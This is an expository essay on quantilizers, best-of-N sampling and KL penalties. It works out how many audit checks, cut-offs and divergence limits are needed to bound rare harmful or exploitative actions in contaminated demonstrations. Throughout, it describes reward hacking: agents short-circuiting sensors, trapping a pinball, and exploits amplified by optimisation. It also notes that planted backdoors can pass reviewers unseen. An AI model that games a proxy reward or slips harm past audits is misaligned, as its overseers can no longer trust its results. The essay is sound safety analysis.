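Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug companies use it for side effects that never appeared in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains. If none of the 3,000 patients in a trial develops liver failure, for instance, the true rate could still be one in 1,000.

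For a quantilizer, the auditor must also allow for selection. If q is 1%, keeping the harmful share after selection below 0.1% requires ε to be below 0.1% × 1%, or one in 100,000. To show that it is, the auditor needs about 300,000 checks without a single harmful case. The number falls to 60,000 at q = 5% and 15,000 at q = 20%. At five minutes each, 300,000 checks would take one person more than 12 working years.

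Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated that it takes the same number of tests, 299,572 to be exact, to show that a language model misbehaves less than once in 100,000 tries. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. If an auditor checked 2,100 demonstrations and found none harmful, ε could still be as high as 0.14%, and a quantilizer with q = 1% could still choose a harmful action 14% of the time.

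The count also assumes that the checks are independent. An auditor might find it easier to pick 12,000 people at random and check 25 actions by each, but a person who plants one harmful action may well plant several. Kaur describes a standard correction that divides the number of checks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of checks per group and ρ is the correlation within a group. With 25 checks per person and a correlation of 0.1, the 300,000 checks are equivalent to only about 88,000 independent ones. The correction is approximate, but positive correlation certainly reduces the effective number of checks.

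The auditor also can't restart the count after finding a harmful case. If the true rate is one in 100,000, there is a 5% chance that a run of 300,000 checks will be clean. An auditor who starts a new run after each harmful case will eventually get a clean one, whatever the true rate. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound that stays valid however often the tester looks at the results and whenever the tester stops. The bound is an upper limit on the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. It covers only unseen kinds because developers can often fix or plan for the ones they know about. If a quantilizer's designer could reliably remove every known kind of harmful action, the chance of an unseen kind would replace ε, and selection could still multiply it by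 up to 1/q.

Other approaches need fewer checks, but each supports a narrower conclusion. The auditor could rank the actions first and sample only from the top 1%. If 3,000 sampled actions all proved harmless, that would directly put the harmful share after selection below 0.1%, with a hundredth as many checks. But the result would hold only for that cut-off, proxy score and task, and an agent that faces a new situation at every step has a new top 1% each time.

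Another approach is to extrapolate. Jones and colleagues measured how likely each test query was to produce a harmful answer, then used the ten highest values to predict the worst case in a much larger set. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, their misuse predictions were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. This works when the risk grows smoothly from common cases to rare ones. A handful of planted demonstrations may not follow that trend, and a tenfold error matters a lot when the tolerable rate is one in 100,000.

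These counts all assume that the checker recognises harm on seeing it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, similarly advises them to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for side effects when a trial reports none. If the checker misses half of the harmful demonstrations at random, twice as many clean checks are needed, so 300,000 becomes 600,000. An auditor can estimate the checker's success rate by slipping known harmful examples into the sample, much as Kaur recommends trying out a test on a model already known to have the dangerous ability.

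But the auditor can only plant the kinds of examples they have thought of. If a back door looks like ordinary code to every reviewer, even 300,000 checks will not find it.

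## How should the cut-off be set when some demonstrations are known to be bad?

A designer who cannot find every harmful demonstration can still limit the damage by choosing a larger q, though this lowers the proxy score. The best cut-off maximises the guarantee, which is the expected proxy score minus k/q, where k is the upper limit on the demonstrators' average hidden cost.

### A worked example

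Suppose proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The top fraction q then has scores from 1 − q to 1, which average 1 − q/2, so the guarantee is

1 − q/2 − k/q.

Lowering q reduces the loss q/2 but increases the loss k/q. Their sum is smallest when the two losses are equal, at q = √(2k), and the guaranteed performance is then 1 − √(2k).

If 0.1% of the demonstrations are harmful and each does 1 unit of harm (enough to cancel the best possible score), k is 0.001 and the best q is about 4.5%. If each instead does 100 units, k is 0.1 and the best q is about 45%.

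| Harm per harmful demonstration | k | Best q | Guaranteed performance | Imitation's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 4.5% | 0.955 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 14% | 0.859 | 0.490 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 45% | 0.553 | 0.400 |
| 500 | 0.5 | 100% | 0 | 0 |

When k is 0.5 or more, the formula gives a q of 100% or more, so plain imitation is best. But the guarantee for plain imitation is zero or negative at these values of k, so a designer who loses nothing by leaving the task undone may prefer not to use the agent.

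The same reasoning works for any spread of scores. The guarantee is the probability-weighted sum of the selected actions' scores, minus the fixed amount k, all divided by q. Suppose the designer adds actions one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring. Each new action raises the guarantee if its score is higher than the guarantee so far, so the designer should stop when the next score is no higher. In the example with k = 0.001, this happens at a score of 0.955, which is also the guaranteed performance.

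The best q depends heavily on the shape of the distribution of scores. If scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best q is about 0.3% when k is 0.001 and about 18% when k is 0.1. This hundredfold increase in k multiplies the best q by more than 50, compared with 10 when scores are evenly spread. The designer can manage this problem by scoring the demonstrations and checking how the scores are distributed.

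The calculation also assumes that a unit of score exactly offsets a unit of harm. A designer with a fixed limit on harm may need a larger q. At k = 0.001 and q = 4.5%, the expected hidden cost could be as high as 0.022. Limiting it to 0.01 requires a q of at least 10%, which lowers the guaranteed performance only slightly, from 0.955 to 0.94.

### A theorem about corrupt rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) reached a similar answer for an agent that learns from rewards instead of demonstrations. The agent moves between a finite number of states, meaning situations it can be in, and observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each. The observed reward is the true one except in a few corrupt states, where it may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and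 gives it the maximum reward. The designer knows the largest number of states that could be corrupt, but not which ones.

The agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. The theorem requires that the agent can reach any state and remain in it. It also requires high-reward states to be plentiful, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more.

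Let ε be the largest possible fraction of corrupt states. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Because high rewards are plentiful, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all states reach the threshold.
2. At most a fraction ε of all states are corrupt, so the agent picks a corrupt one with probability at most ε/(1 − δ).
3. In the worst case a corrupt state has a true reward of 0. Every other state the agent might pick has a true reward of at least δ.
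4. The agent's expected true reward per step is therefore at least δ(1 − ε/(1 − δ)).
5. This is largest when δ = 1 − √ε, where it equals (1 − √ε)².

The agent's regret is the true reward it loses per step in the long run compared with an agent that knows which states are corrupt. No agent can average more than 1, so the regret is at most 1 − (1 − √ε)², where ε is the fraction of states that are corrupt. If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the best threshold is 0.97 and the regret is at most about 0.06. At 1%, the best threshold is 0.90 and the limit on regret is 0.19. At 10%, the threshold is 0.68 and the limit is 0.53.

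Under the same assumptions, Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent that maximises observed reward can have a regret close to 1, and so can an agent that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The second agent may still settle on a single state that looks best, and it cannot discover that this state is corrupt. An agent that chooses at random among many good states is unlikely to end up in a corrupt one.

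### Why both answers contain a square root

In both calculations, widening the selection increases one part of the loss and reduces another. The total loss is q/2 + k/q in the worked example and s + ε/s − ε in the theorem, where s = 1 − δ. Each total is smallest when its growing and shrinking terms are equal, so the best width is proportional to the square root of k in the example and of ε in the theorem. If contamination quadruples, the best width therefore doubles, and the minimum loss roughly doubles.

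At the theorem's best threshold, the corrupt share of the selected states is at most ε/√ε, or √ε, so corruption of 0.1% can rise to 3.2%. The theorem lacks the factor of 2 in the worked example's √(2k) because Everitt and colleagues credit each honest state with only the threshold reward, while the example uses the average score above the cut-off. The square root comes from scores that are evenly spread, or at least as plentiful near the top as the theorem assumes, and normally distributed scores don't produce a square root.

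A reward threshold also differs from a top-fraction cut-off. It fixes the lowest acceptable score, so the share of actions selected depends on how many reach that score. Setting q fixes the share instead, and the lowest score selected can vary. A threshold of 0.9 and a q of 10% select the same actions when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If few honest states reach the threshold, most of the selected states may be corrupt. This can also happen with a rule that keeps every action close to the best score. But a threshold can be safer than a fixed fraction q when good states are common. If 1% of the states are corrupt and half of all states reach 0.9, a threshold of 0.9 gives a selection that is at most 2% corrupt, compared with up to 10% for a quantilizer with q = 10%. A designer who doesn't know how common good actions are is safer with q.

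Everitt and colleagues suggest that a threshold might have helped in the boat-racing game. Circling for points scored only about 20% more than a winning strategy, so an agent willing to give up about 20% of its observed reward could have chosen at random from many winning routes.

A small grid-world experiment also tested thresholds. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, goal tiles had a reward of 0.9, and empty tiles had 0.1. With one corrupt state in 25, the theorem's recommended threshold is 0.8, which guarantees an average true reward of at least 0.64. With that threshold, the agent averaged 0.765 when there were four goal tiles but only 0.049 when there was one. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 raised the one-goal average to 0.378. A standard learning algorithm that maximised observed reward averaged less than 0.04 however many goal tiles there were.

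The poor result with one goal doesn't contradict the theorem, which would have required a fifth of the tiles to have a true reward of at least 0.8. It also doesn't show that 0.2 is a better threshold, because both thresholds exclude the empty tiles and admit the goal and the corrupt tile. An agent that followed the definition exactly would have averaged about 0.45 with either, so the difference must have come from how the programmed agent learned and chose.

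In most real tasks, an agent can't collect reward by staying in one place. Choosing at random among high-scoring plans is a poor substitute, because many plans may get their reward from the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues therefore define a more general agent that chooses among plans whose rewards come from separate sets of states. This agent has a similar bound, but the guarantee is often much weaker, and they describe it as unsuitable for practical use.

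### When the estimates are wrong

The worked example needs upper limits on both ε and the harm each harmful demonstration does. Everitt and colleagues need no separate limit on harm because they keep all true rewards between 0 and 1. They also proved that some limit on corruption is essential, because if any state could be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case regret would be at least half that of the worst possible agent.

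In the worked example, only the product of ε and the harm, k, matters, and a hundredfold error in either one changes q by a factor of ten. Overestimates do much less damage than underestimates. If the true k is 0.001 but the designer assumes 0.1, q is 45% and the guaranteed performance falls from 0.955 to 0.774. If the true k is 0.1 but the designer assumes 0.001, q is 4.5% and the guarantee falls from 0.553 to −1.26. An overestimate can at worst turn the quantilizer into an imitator, while the loss from an underestimate is unbounded. The designer should therefore use the highest plausible values of ε and harm rather than the most likely ones.

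An audit that finds no harmful demonstrations in n checks puts an upper limit of about 3/n on ε. If scores are evenly spread and harm is at most C, the best q is √(6C/n). For C = 1, this is 4.5% after 3,000 clean checks and 0.45% after 300,000. But a clean audit gives no information about C, because the auditor hasn't seen any of the harm.

Statisticians have a similar problem when they estimate an average from data that may contain corrupt entries. *Robust estimation algorithms don't need to know the corruption level* (Jain, Orlitsky and Ravindrakumar, 2022) explains that most of their methods require an upper limit on the corrupt fraction. A limit that is too high makes the estimate less accurate, and the method's guarantee no longer holds if the limit is too low. *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study* (2025) reports tests on data that was 20% corrupt.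 Most methods gave nearly the same results whatever level the user assumed, and one got worse only when the assumed level was too low.

When the corrupt fraction is the only unknown, Jain and colleagues found a way to avoid having to know the limit in advance. The user runs the method with many limits and picks the lowest one whose answer is consistent with the answers from all the higher ones. The error is then at most about three times what it would be if the user knew the true fraction.

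This fails when the natural spread of the data is also unknown. Suppose 90% of the readings are 0 and 10% are 21. The true average is 2.1 if the high readings are genuine and 0 if they are corrupt, and the data can't show which. A designer who finds that 1% of the demonstrations score far above the rest has the same problem, since the scores alone don't show whether those demonstrators are experts or cheats. Comparing several cut-offs doesn't help, because the harm doesn't appear in the score at any of them.

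### Measuring harm instead of guessing it

The essay *soft optimization makes the value target bigger* rejects deriving q from a limit on hidden cost, because designers know neither the cost function nor how much cost is too much. It proposes measuring the proxy score's error instead. People would judge the true value of some actions that the designer held back from training, and the proxy's average error on those actions would give an upper limit that can serve as k.

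This replaces two guesses with one measurement, but a sample can easily miss rare harms, so the designer still has to assume a limit on how bad an unseen harm could be. The essay sets this limit by assuming that all true values lie between 0 and 1. It also finds that a quantilizer isn't always the best design, because if the score is very unreliable at the top of the ranking, the best strategy may drop the highest-scoring actions as well as the low-scoring ones.

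*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more developed method. They start with a trusted agent and a record of its actions, each labelled by whether it broke a rule. They then limit how much more likely a new agent can be to take any action than the trusted agent is. This limit plays roughly the role of 1/q. To set it, they try values from low to high. For each value, they reweight the record to estimate how often the new agent would break the rule, and add an allowance in case its next action is as bad as possible. They stop before the estimate exceeds the user's stated tolerance. If the data don't support even the lowest value, the new agent behaves like the trusted one.

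Testing cut-offs from cautious to aggressive and stopping at the first failure avoids the common mistake of estimating the harm at many cut-offs and choosing the strictest one that looks safe. That choice tends to land on a cut-off whose harm was underestimated by chance.

The method requires that people can recognise harm in the record, that harm has a known maximum, and that the trusted agent's own rate of harm is within the tolerance. It also needs a lot of data when the tolerance is low. For a quantilizer with q = 1%, the next action can have a weight of 100, while the recorded ones average 1. With a tolerance of 0.1%, allowing for that action alone requires about 100,000 labelled demonstrations, even if all of them are harmless. The guarantee is an average over situations, so the agent could still do much more harm in some situations than in others.

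Caution doesn't always reduce performance. Prinster and colleagues tested their method on a simulated problem modelled on the design of biological molecules, where some proposed sequences are invalid. Without a limit, the share of invalid proposals soon rose above 80%. A moderate limit slightly improved the results, probably because the agent wasted fewer trials on invalid sequences.

### Retreating to imitation

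If a designer has no credible upper limit on ε or on harm, and no labelled record from which to derive one, they have no basis for choosing a q below 100%. The only remaining option is q = 100%, which means imitating the demonstrations.

This can give up a lot. With k = 0.001, the guarantee in the worked example falls from 0.955 to 0.499. If people succeed at a task once in 100 attempts, an imitator fails 99 times in 100, while a quantilizer with q = 1% could succeed every time if the score ranked the successes highest. The loss is smaller when the score is a poor guide to success. In Carey's tests, a quantilizer with q = 1% clearly beat imitation at controlling a simulated hopping robot, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

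Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that the great promise of highly capable AI is to do things that people don't know how to do, such as curing cancer, and that this depends on rewarding outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent that fully optimises a flawed objective causes a catastrophe, and prove that limiting its capabilities by the right amount both prevents this and produces valuable results. The proof supports looking for an intermediate setting, but it can't be used to work out the right q. A quantilizer also gains less from an intermediate setting than some other designs might, because it can choose only actions that already have some probability under the base distribution.

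Imitation still has an expected hidden cost of up to k. If that is too high for the designer, changing the cut-off won't help, because every smaller q has a higher bound.

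## Do best-of-N sampling and KL penalties amplify rare harmful actions more?

Developers seldom run an exact quantilizer. They usually raise a language model's scores with best-of-N sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of N answers, or with reinforcement learning under a KL penalty, which rewards high scores but deducts points as the model's behaviour moves away from the original model's. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) gives ChatGPT as the most prominent example of the second approach and describes quantilizing as closely related to it. All three methods start from a base distribution and shift probability towards high scores. Best-of-N can't multiply any action's probability by more than N, but a limit on KL divergence sets no such maximum.

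### Best-of-N and the ceiling of N

Best-of-N can choose an action only if it is among the N draws, which happens with probability at most N × D(a). So no action becomes more than N times as likely as under the base distribution D, and expected hidden cost rises by at most a factor of N. With N = 1/q, this is the same bound as a quantilizer's.

The two methods behave differently below that ceiling. If harmful actions always rank first, best-of-N picks one whenever at least one of its N draws is harmful, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^N.

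| Contamination rate ε | Harmful share, quantilizer with q = 1% | Harmful share, best-of-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 100% | 63% |
| 5% | 100% | 99% |

Best-of-100 is less harmful than the quantilizer at ε = 1% because 37% of the time none of its draws comes from the top 1%, so it picks an ordinary action. This also makes it a slightly weaker optimiser, since its choice outranks 99% of the base distribution on average, compared with 99.5% for the quantilizer. A quantilizer with q of about 2% has the same average rank as best-of-100, and its harmful share is only 5% at ε = 0.1% and 50% at ε = 1%. At equal average rank, best-of-100 therefore amplifies top-ranked harm almost twice as much when ε = 0.1%.

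The gap is smaller when the scores overlap. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and ε = 1%, the harmful share is 32% for a quantilizer with q = 1%, about 27% for best-of-100, and 22% for a quantilizer with q = 2%.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse a version of best-of-N that draws N answers and picks at random from the top N/M. Apart from a small sampling error, this is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, though they call it a regularised form of best-of-N. It can make an action at most M times as likely, however many answers the developer draws, whereas in ordinary best-of-N every extra draw raises that ceiling. Picking from the top 10 of 1,000 answers therefore has the same ceiling as best-of-100. If 1% of actions are harmful and they rank first, picking this way chooses a harmful action about 88%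 of the time, compared with 63% for best-of-100 and 100% for an exact quantilizer.

### How rare scoring errors limit best-of-N

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved an upper limit on how far best-of-N falls short of a better model. The limit has two parts. One shrinks as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good answer. The other grows in proportion to √(N × mean squared error), where the error is the gap between the proxy score and the true value, and the mean is taken over the base distribution.

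A small calculation shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a score is exact on 99% of answers and 0.1 too high on the other 1%, and those overrated answers rank first. The mean squared error is 0.0001. Best-of-100 picks an overrated answer 63% of the time, so it overrates its choice by about 0.06 on average. If the same mean squared error came from an error of 1 on 0.01% of answers, best-of-100 would pick an overrated answer only 1% of the time, and the average overrating would be 0.01. It would also be 0.01 if every score were 0.01 too high. A given mean squared error causes the most overrating when it is concentrated on roughly one answer in N, because the error on those answers can then be large and the N draws will probably still include one of them.

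Huang and colleagues also proved that this loss can occur by constructing cases in which best-of-N loses about √(N × mean squared error) through answers that the base distribution rarely produces. A developer can balance the two parts by tuning N, but even the best N can leave a larger loss than necessary. Their alternative draws many answers and chooses among them with weights proportional to how far each score exceeds a threshold. Once the threshold is set, the method's guarantee doesn't get worse with more draws.

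Sriraman and Block judged best-of-N more favourably, using win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats one drawn from the base distribution. They proved that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is close to optimal by that measure. Win rate makes sense for judging the general quality of a chatbot's answers, but a clumsy answer and a disastrous one each count as one loss. A 0.1% chance of catastrophe lowers win rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, so the result gives little reassurance about rare, severe harm.

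A developer might look for the N beyond which results get worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, as N increases, the average true reward under best-of-N either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. But the developer has to measure the true reward to find the turning point, and a small test can miss rare harms.

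### A KL limit controls the average change

KL divergence measures how far a new distribution P has moved from the base distribution D:

KL = sum over all actions of P(a) × ln(P(a)/D(a)).

The logarithm measures how much more likely each action has become, and the sum averages this over the actions the new policy takes. An action that becomes e (about 2.7) times as likely has a log-ratio of 1 nat. A quantilizer makes every action wholly inside its top fraction exactly 1/q times as likely, so its average and largest log-ratios are both ln(1/q). For other policies, the largest log-ratio can be far above the average.

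Suppose ε is 0.1% and a policy raises its harmful share to s while keeping the relative probabilities of the harmful actions the same, and likewise for the harmless ones. This is the cheapest way to reach that share, and its KL divergence is

s × ln(s/ε) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s)/(1 − ε)).

At s = 22%, the KL divergence is about 1 nat. The harmful actions have become about 220 times as likely, a log-ratio of 5.4, but they make up only about a fifth of the policy's actions. The rest have become slightly less likely, which lowers the average log-ratio. A quantilizer with a KL divergence of 1 nat has a q of 37% and a harmful share of at most 0.27%.

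*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) uses the known result that the KL divergence for best-of-N is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N. The table compares the highest harmful share each approach allows at about the same KL divergence when ε is 0.1%.

| KL divergence | Quantilizer | Best-of-N | Any policy within the KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 0.27% (q = 37%) | 0.6% (N = 6) | 22% |
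| 2 nats | 0.74% (q = 14%) | 1.9% (N = 19) | 39% |
| 3 nats | 2% (q = 5%) | 5.3% (N = 54) | 53% |
| 6.9 nats | 100% (q = 0.1%) | 93% (N = 2,700) | 100% |

A policy that takes only harmful actions has a KL divergence of at least ln(1/ε), which is 6.9 nats here. Rarity gives little protection, because making the harmful actions a thousand times rarer adds only another 6.9 nats.

### What a KL penalty does in practice

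The last column of the table shows what a KL limit permits, which isn't necessarily what training produces. Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise the average proxy score minus β times the KL divergence, where β is a weight the developer sets. The policy that does this best gives each action a probability proportional to D(a) × e^(U(a)/β). *GARDO* (2025) points out that if two outputs were equally likely to begin with, their relative probability under this policy depends only on the gap between their scores, divided by β.

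Suppose all harmless actions score 0, all harmful ones score 1, and ε is 0.1%. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.5, the harmful share is 0.7%. It rises to 13% at β = 0.2 and 96% at β = 0.1. Doubling the score gap has the same effect as halving β, so an exploit becomes more likely the more points it adds. A quantilizer and best-of-N use only the order of the scores, so beating the next-best action by a million points instead of one doesn't make an exploit any more likely.

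A KL penalty is much less dangerous when no action scores far above the rest. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and β is 0.01, the top-scoring actions become about 100 times as likely. With ε = 0.1% and the harmful actions ranked first, the harmful share is 9.5%, the same as for best-of-100.

Many systems for mathematics and programming use a pass-or-fail score, which also limits the damage. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) proves that when exploits and genuine answers to a question score equally, the best policy under a KL penalty increases both by the same factor, so their relative shares stay the same. Suppose 5% of answers pass and a fifth of those are exploits. The exploits start as 1% of all answers and can rise to at most 20%, the same share a quantilizer with q = 5% would give.

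That result holds for each question separately, but the proportions across all questions can still shift. For example, half the questions might be easy, with a 50% pass rate and no exploits, and half might be hard, with a 1% pass rate that comes entirely from exploits. At first, about 2% of passing answers are exploits. As the penalty weakens and almost every answer passes, that share approaches 50%.

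Actual training may also favour exploits over genuine answers to the same question. A network uses the same parameters for all its answers, so an update that makes one answer more likely changes the others too. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, studied this for pass-or-fail scores without a penalty and found two effects on the exploits' share of passing answers. First, exploits contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, which pushes their share up. Second, updates that favour correct answers over failing ones can also favour exploits over correct answers, or correct answers over exploits. The exploits' share grows whenever the sum of the two effects is positive.

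A KL penalty limits how much the probability of an exploit can change, but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. Moya and colleagues put the limit at √(K/2), where K is the KL divergence. At 1 nat, the limit is 71 percentage points, which is much looser than the calculation for ε = 0.1%. They also proved that no adjustment based only on the training scores can guarantee fewer exploits without sacrificing correct answers, because the scores don't distinguish between them.

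### When a few scores are enormous

A KL limit can fail completely if the proxy score has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely high scores are rare but not exponentially rare. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a policy can then have an arbitrarily high average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

For example, suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² for every t ≥ 1, so the average score is 2. One action in a million scores above 1,000. A policy that raises the combined probability of these actions to 1% has an average score of about 22 and a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. Another policy could raise the combined probability of actions that score above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. Its average score is also about 22, but its KL divergence is only 0.00015 nats.

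If those scores are errors, neither policy is any better at the real task. The second takes the extreme actions very rarely, but still 10 million times as often as the base distribution does. If all the hidden cost lies in those actions, expected hidden cost rises by the same factor. A quantilizer with the same KL divergence could raise it by at most 0.015%.

Kwa and colleagues showed only that such policies exist. Whether training produces one depends on the training process. They also found that the scores of the reward models they examined looked roughly normally distributed, without heavy tails. Limiting the range of scores would prevent the extreme case but can create a new problem. For instance, if the designer caps a trading agent's recorded profits and losses, the agent has no incentive to avoid losses beyond the cap.

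Heavy-tailed errors can still be a problem for a quantilizer. Kwa and colleagues also considered an agent that picks at random from the actions whose score exceeds a threshold. They assumed that errors in the score are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail. As the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected actions falls back to that of the base distribution, because nearly all of them exceed the threshold through error. A quantilizer with a very small q would have the same problem. The bound on its expected harm would still hold, but it would take extra risk for no benefit.

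The paper's most reassuring theorem applies when errors have light tails and are independent of true value. In that case, weakening the KL penalty keeps improving real results, provided true value has no upper limit. But an exploit combines a large error with a low true value, so planting exploits in the base distribution breaks the independence assumption.

### One family of limits

KL penalties and quantilizers are the two ends of a family based on Rényi divergence, which has an adjustable order α:

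D_α = (1/(α − 1)) × ln(sum over all actions of P(a) × (P(a)/D(a))^(α − 1)).

Rényi divergence becomes KL divergence as its order α approaches 1. As α increases, the actions whose probability has risen most count for more, and in the limit only the largest ratio of new to original probability matters. Capping that ratio at 1/q and maximising the average proxy score produces a quantilizer.

*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the best policy for the orders in between. This policy drops every action that scores below a threshold t and multiplies the probability of each remaining action by a factor proportional to (U(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1)). At α = 2, the factor is proportional to U(a) − t, which gives Huang and colleagues' alternative to best-of-N. For very large α, the exponent is close to zero, so the policy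 multiplies the probability of every action above the threshold by nearly the same factor, as a quantilizer does.

Best-of-N also belongs to the family if the score is an action's percentile rank. It multiplies each action's probability by N × rank^(N − 1), which matches the formula with t = 0 and α = N/(N − 1). Best-of-2 has order 2, and best-of-100 has order 1.01, which makes it very close to the best policy under a KL penalty on ranks. Best-of-100 still can't multiply an action's probability by more than 100, because ranks can't exceed 1.

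The order of the Rényi divergence strongly affects how much a policy can amplify rare harm. With ε = 0.1% and a limit of 1 nat, the highest possible harmful share is 22% at order 1, 4.2% at order 2, 0.5% at order 10 and 0.27% for a quantilizer. Higher orders protect only when the limit is small. If the harmful actions share the top score, Zhang and colleagues' result implies that a limit of ln(1/ε) lets the policy take only harmful actions, whatever the order.

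### Why developers still use KL penalties

A KL penalty is much easier to train with than a quantilizer's exact limit. The trainer can estimate KL divergence by sampling the model's outputs, comparing their probabilities under the old and new models, and averaging. To enforce a quantilizer's limit, the trainer would need to know the largest ratio between those probabilities over all possible outputs, and a sample can easily miss the output that has it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as the most common way to keep a model where its learned score is accurate, though it also limits how much the model can learn.

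Sampling methods avoid training but take more computing power to run. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, notes that best-of-N is simple and works with almost any model. But it needs N draws for every answer, and a quantilizer needs at least about 1/q, while a KL-trained model needs only one. At q = 0.1%, a quantilizer needs about 1,000 draws for 6.9 nats of selection. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* argues that this is probably a poor use of computing power compared with training a larger model for longer.

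A developer can combine the two approaches by training with a KL penalty and then capping how much more likely any output may become. The original and trained models both assign a probability to each output, so the system can check the ratio before acting and reject outputs whose probability has risen too far. Prinster and colleagues' method, which limits a new agent's departure from a trusted one, uses such a cap. The cap restores a limit on amplification, and the trainer doesn't have to find the worst output in advance.

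## What have experiments with contaminated demonstrations found?

A few searches turned up no experiment that tests the rule h/q directly. Such a test would involve planting a known share of harmful demonstrations, running a quantilizer at several values of q, and counting how often it did harm. Some studies come close to this, and others show what happens when methods stronger than quantilizing learn from contaminated data.

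### The nearest tests

The closest experiment is the grid world in which Everitt and colleagues tested reward thresholds, though it contains no demonstrations. One of its 25 tiles is corrupt, so ε is 4%. Every threshold they tried keeps only the corrupt tile and the goal tiles, so the fraction kept depends on the number of goal tiles, which they varied. The table compares the true reward a quantilizer should get with the average they measured over the three thresholds, with 100 runs at each.

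| Goal tiles | Fraction kept, q | Expected corrupt share, ε/q | Expected true reward | Measured true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 50% | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 12% | 33% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 20% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The results are close to the prediction with two or four goals but well below it with one goal, evidently because the programmed agent didn't choose evenly among the tiles it kept. The good match in the other rows may therefore be partly luck.

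Two studies of imitation learning each supply half of the missing experiment. *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning* (2025) corrupts a chosen share of recorded trajectories in four ways: reversing positive rewards, adding noise to the recorded situations, shuffling the situations that followed, and adding noise to the actions. None of these makes a bad trajectory score well. Reversed rewards lower the ranking of good recordings, and noisy actions would usually score worse than the originals. The study therefore covers something like sensor failure or clumsiness, while the danger for a quantilizer comes from harmful actions that score well.

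*Quantile Filtered Imitation Learning* (2021) varies the cut-off. Its agent imitates only actions whose estimated value is above a chosen quantile, so it closely resembles a quantilizer. In a synthetic test with 50 runs per setting, stricter cut-offs gave less biased but more variable results, so the best cut-off depended on how much data the agent had. None of the demonstrated actions in that test were harmful, but the result suggests that strict cut-offs have a drawback the formulas for q leave out, because they leave the agent few examples to learn from.

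### Quantilizers trained on human play

That cost matters in the 2019 experiments by Carey, who trained quantilizers on recordings of people playing three games. In each game the proxy score leaves something out:

- In Mountain Car, the player should drive a car out of a valley to a finish line as fast as possible. The proxy score is how far to the right the car is.
- In Hopper, a one-legged robot should travel forward without falling. The proxy score is how far it leans forward at the ankle.
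- In Video Pinball, the proxy score is the game's own score. The true score subtracts a penalty for time the ball spends trapped between two bumpers.

Carey personally recorded all 901 Mountain Car trajectories, and produced the 3,835 Hopper trajectories with a student volunteer in about four hours. The 380 Video Pinball trajectories came from a public collection of human play. For each game, Carey ranked the trajectories by proxy score, kept the top 50%, 25%, 10% or 1%, and trained a neural network to copy the players' moves. He compared these networks with an imitator trained on all the trajectories and a reinforcement learner that maximised the proxy score.

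The quantilizers beat the maximisers on all three tasks. The Mountain Car maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish line, and the Hopper maximiser leaned forward and fell over. The pinball maximiser trapped the ball, and how badly it lost depends on the penalty size the experimenter chose.

Plain imitation was much harder to beat, and only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly did so. The other Hopper quantilizers were about as good as the imitator, and the quantilizers in the other two games did somewhat worse. In Hopper, people who leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so ranking by lean picked out good recordings. Hopper also had the most data, with about 38 recordings in the top 1%, compared with nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball.

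Pinball is the game where the cost bound applies and where human players may have used an exploit, the ball trap. A single recording of a player who had mastered the trap would make ε about 0.26%, and would probably make up about a quarter of the top 1%. Carey doesn't say how many players used it, so the experiment's contamination rate is unknown.

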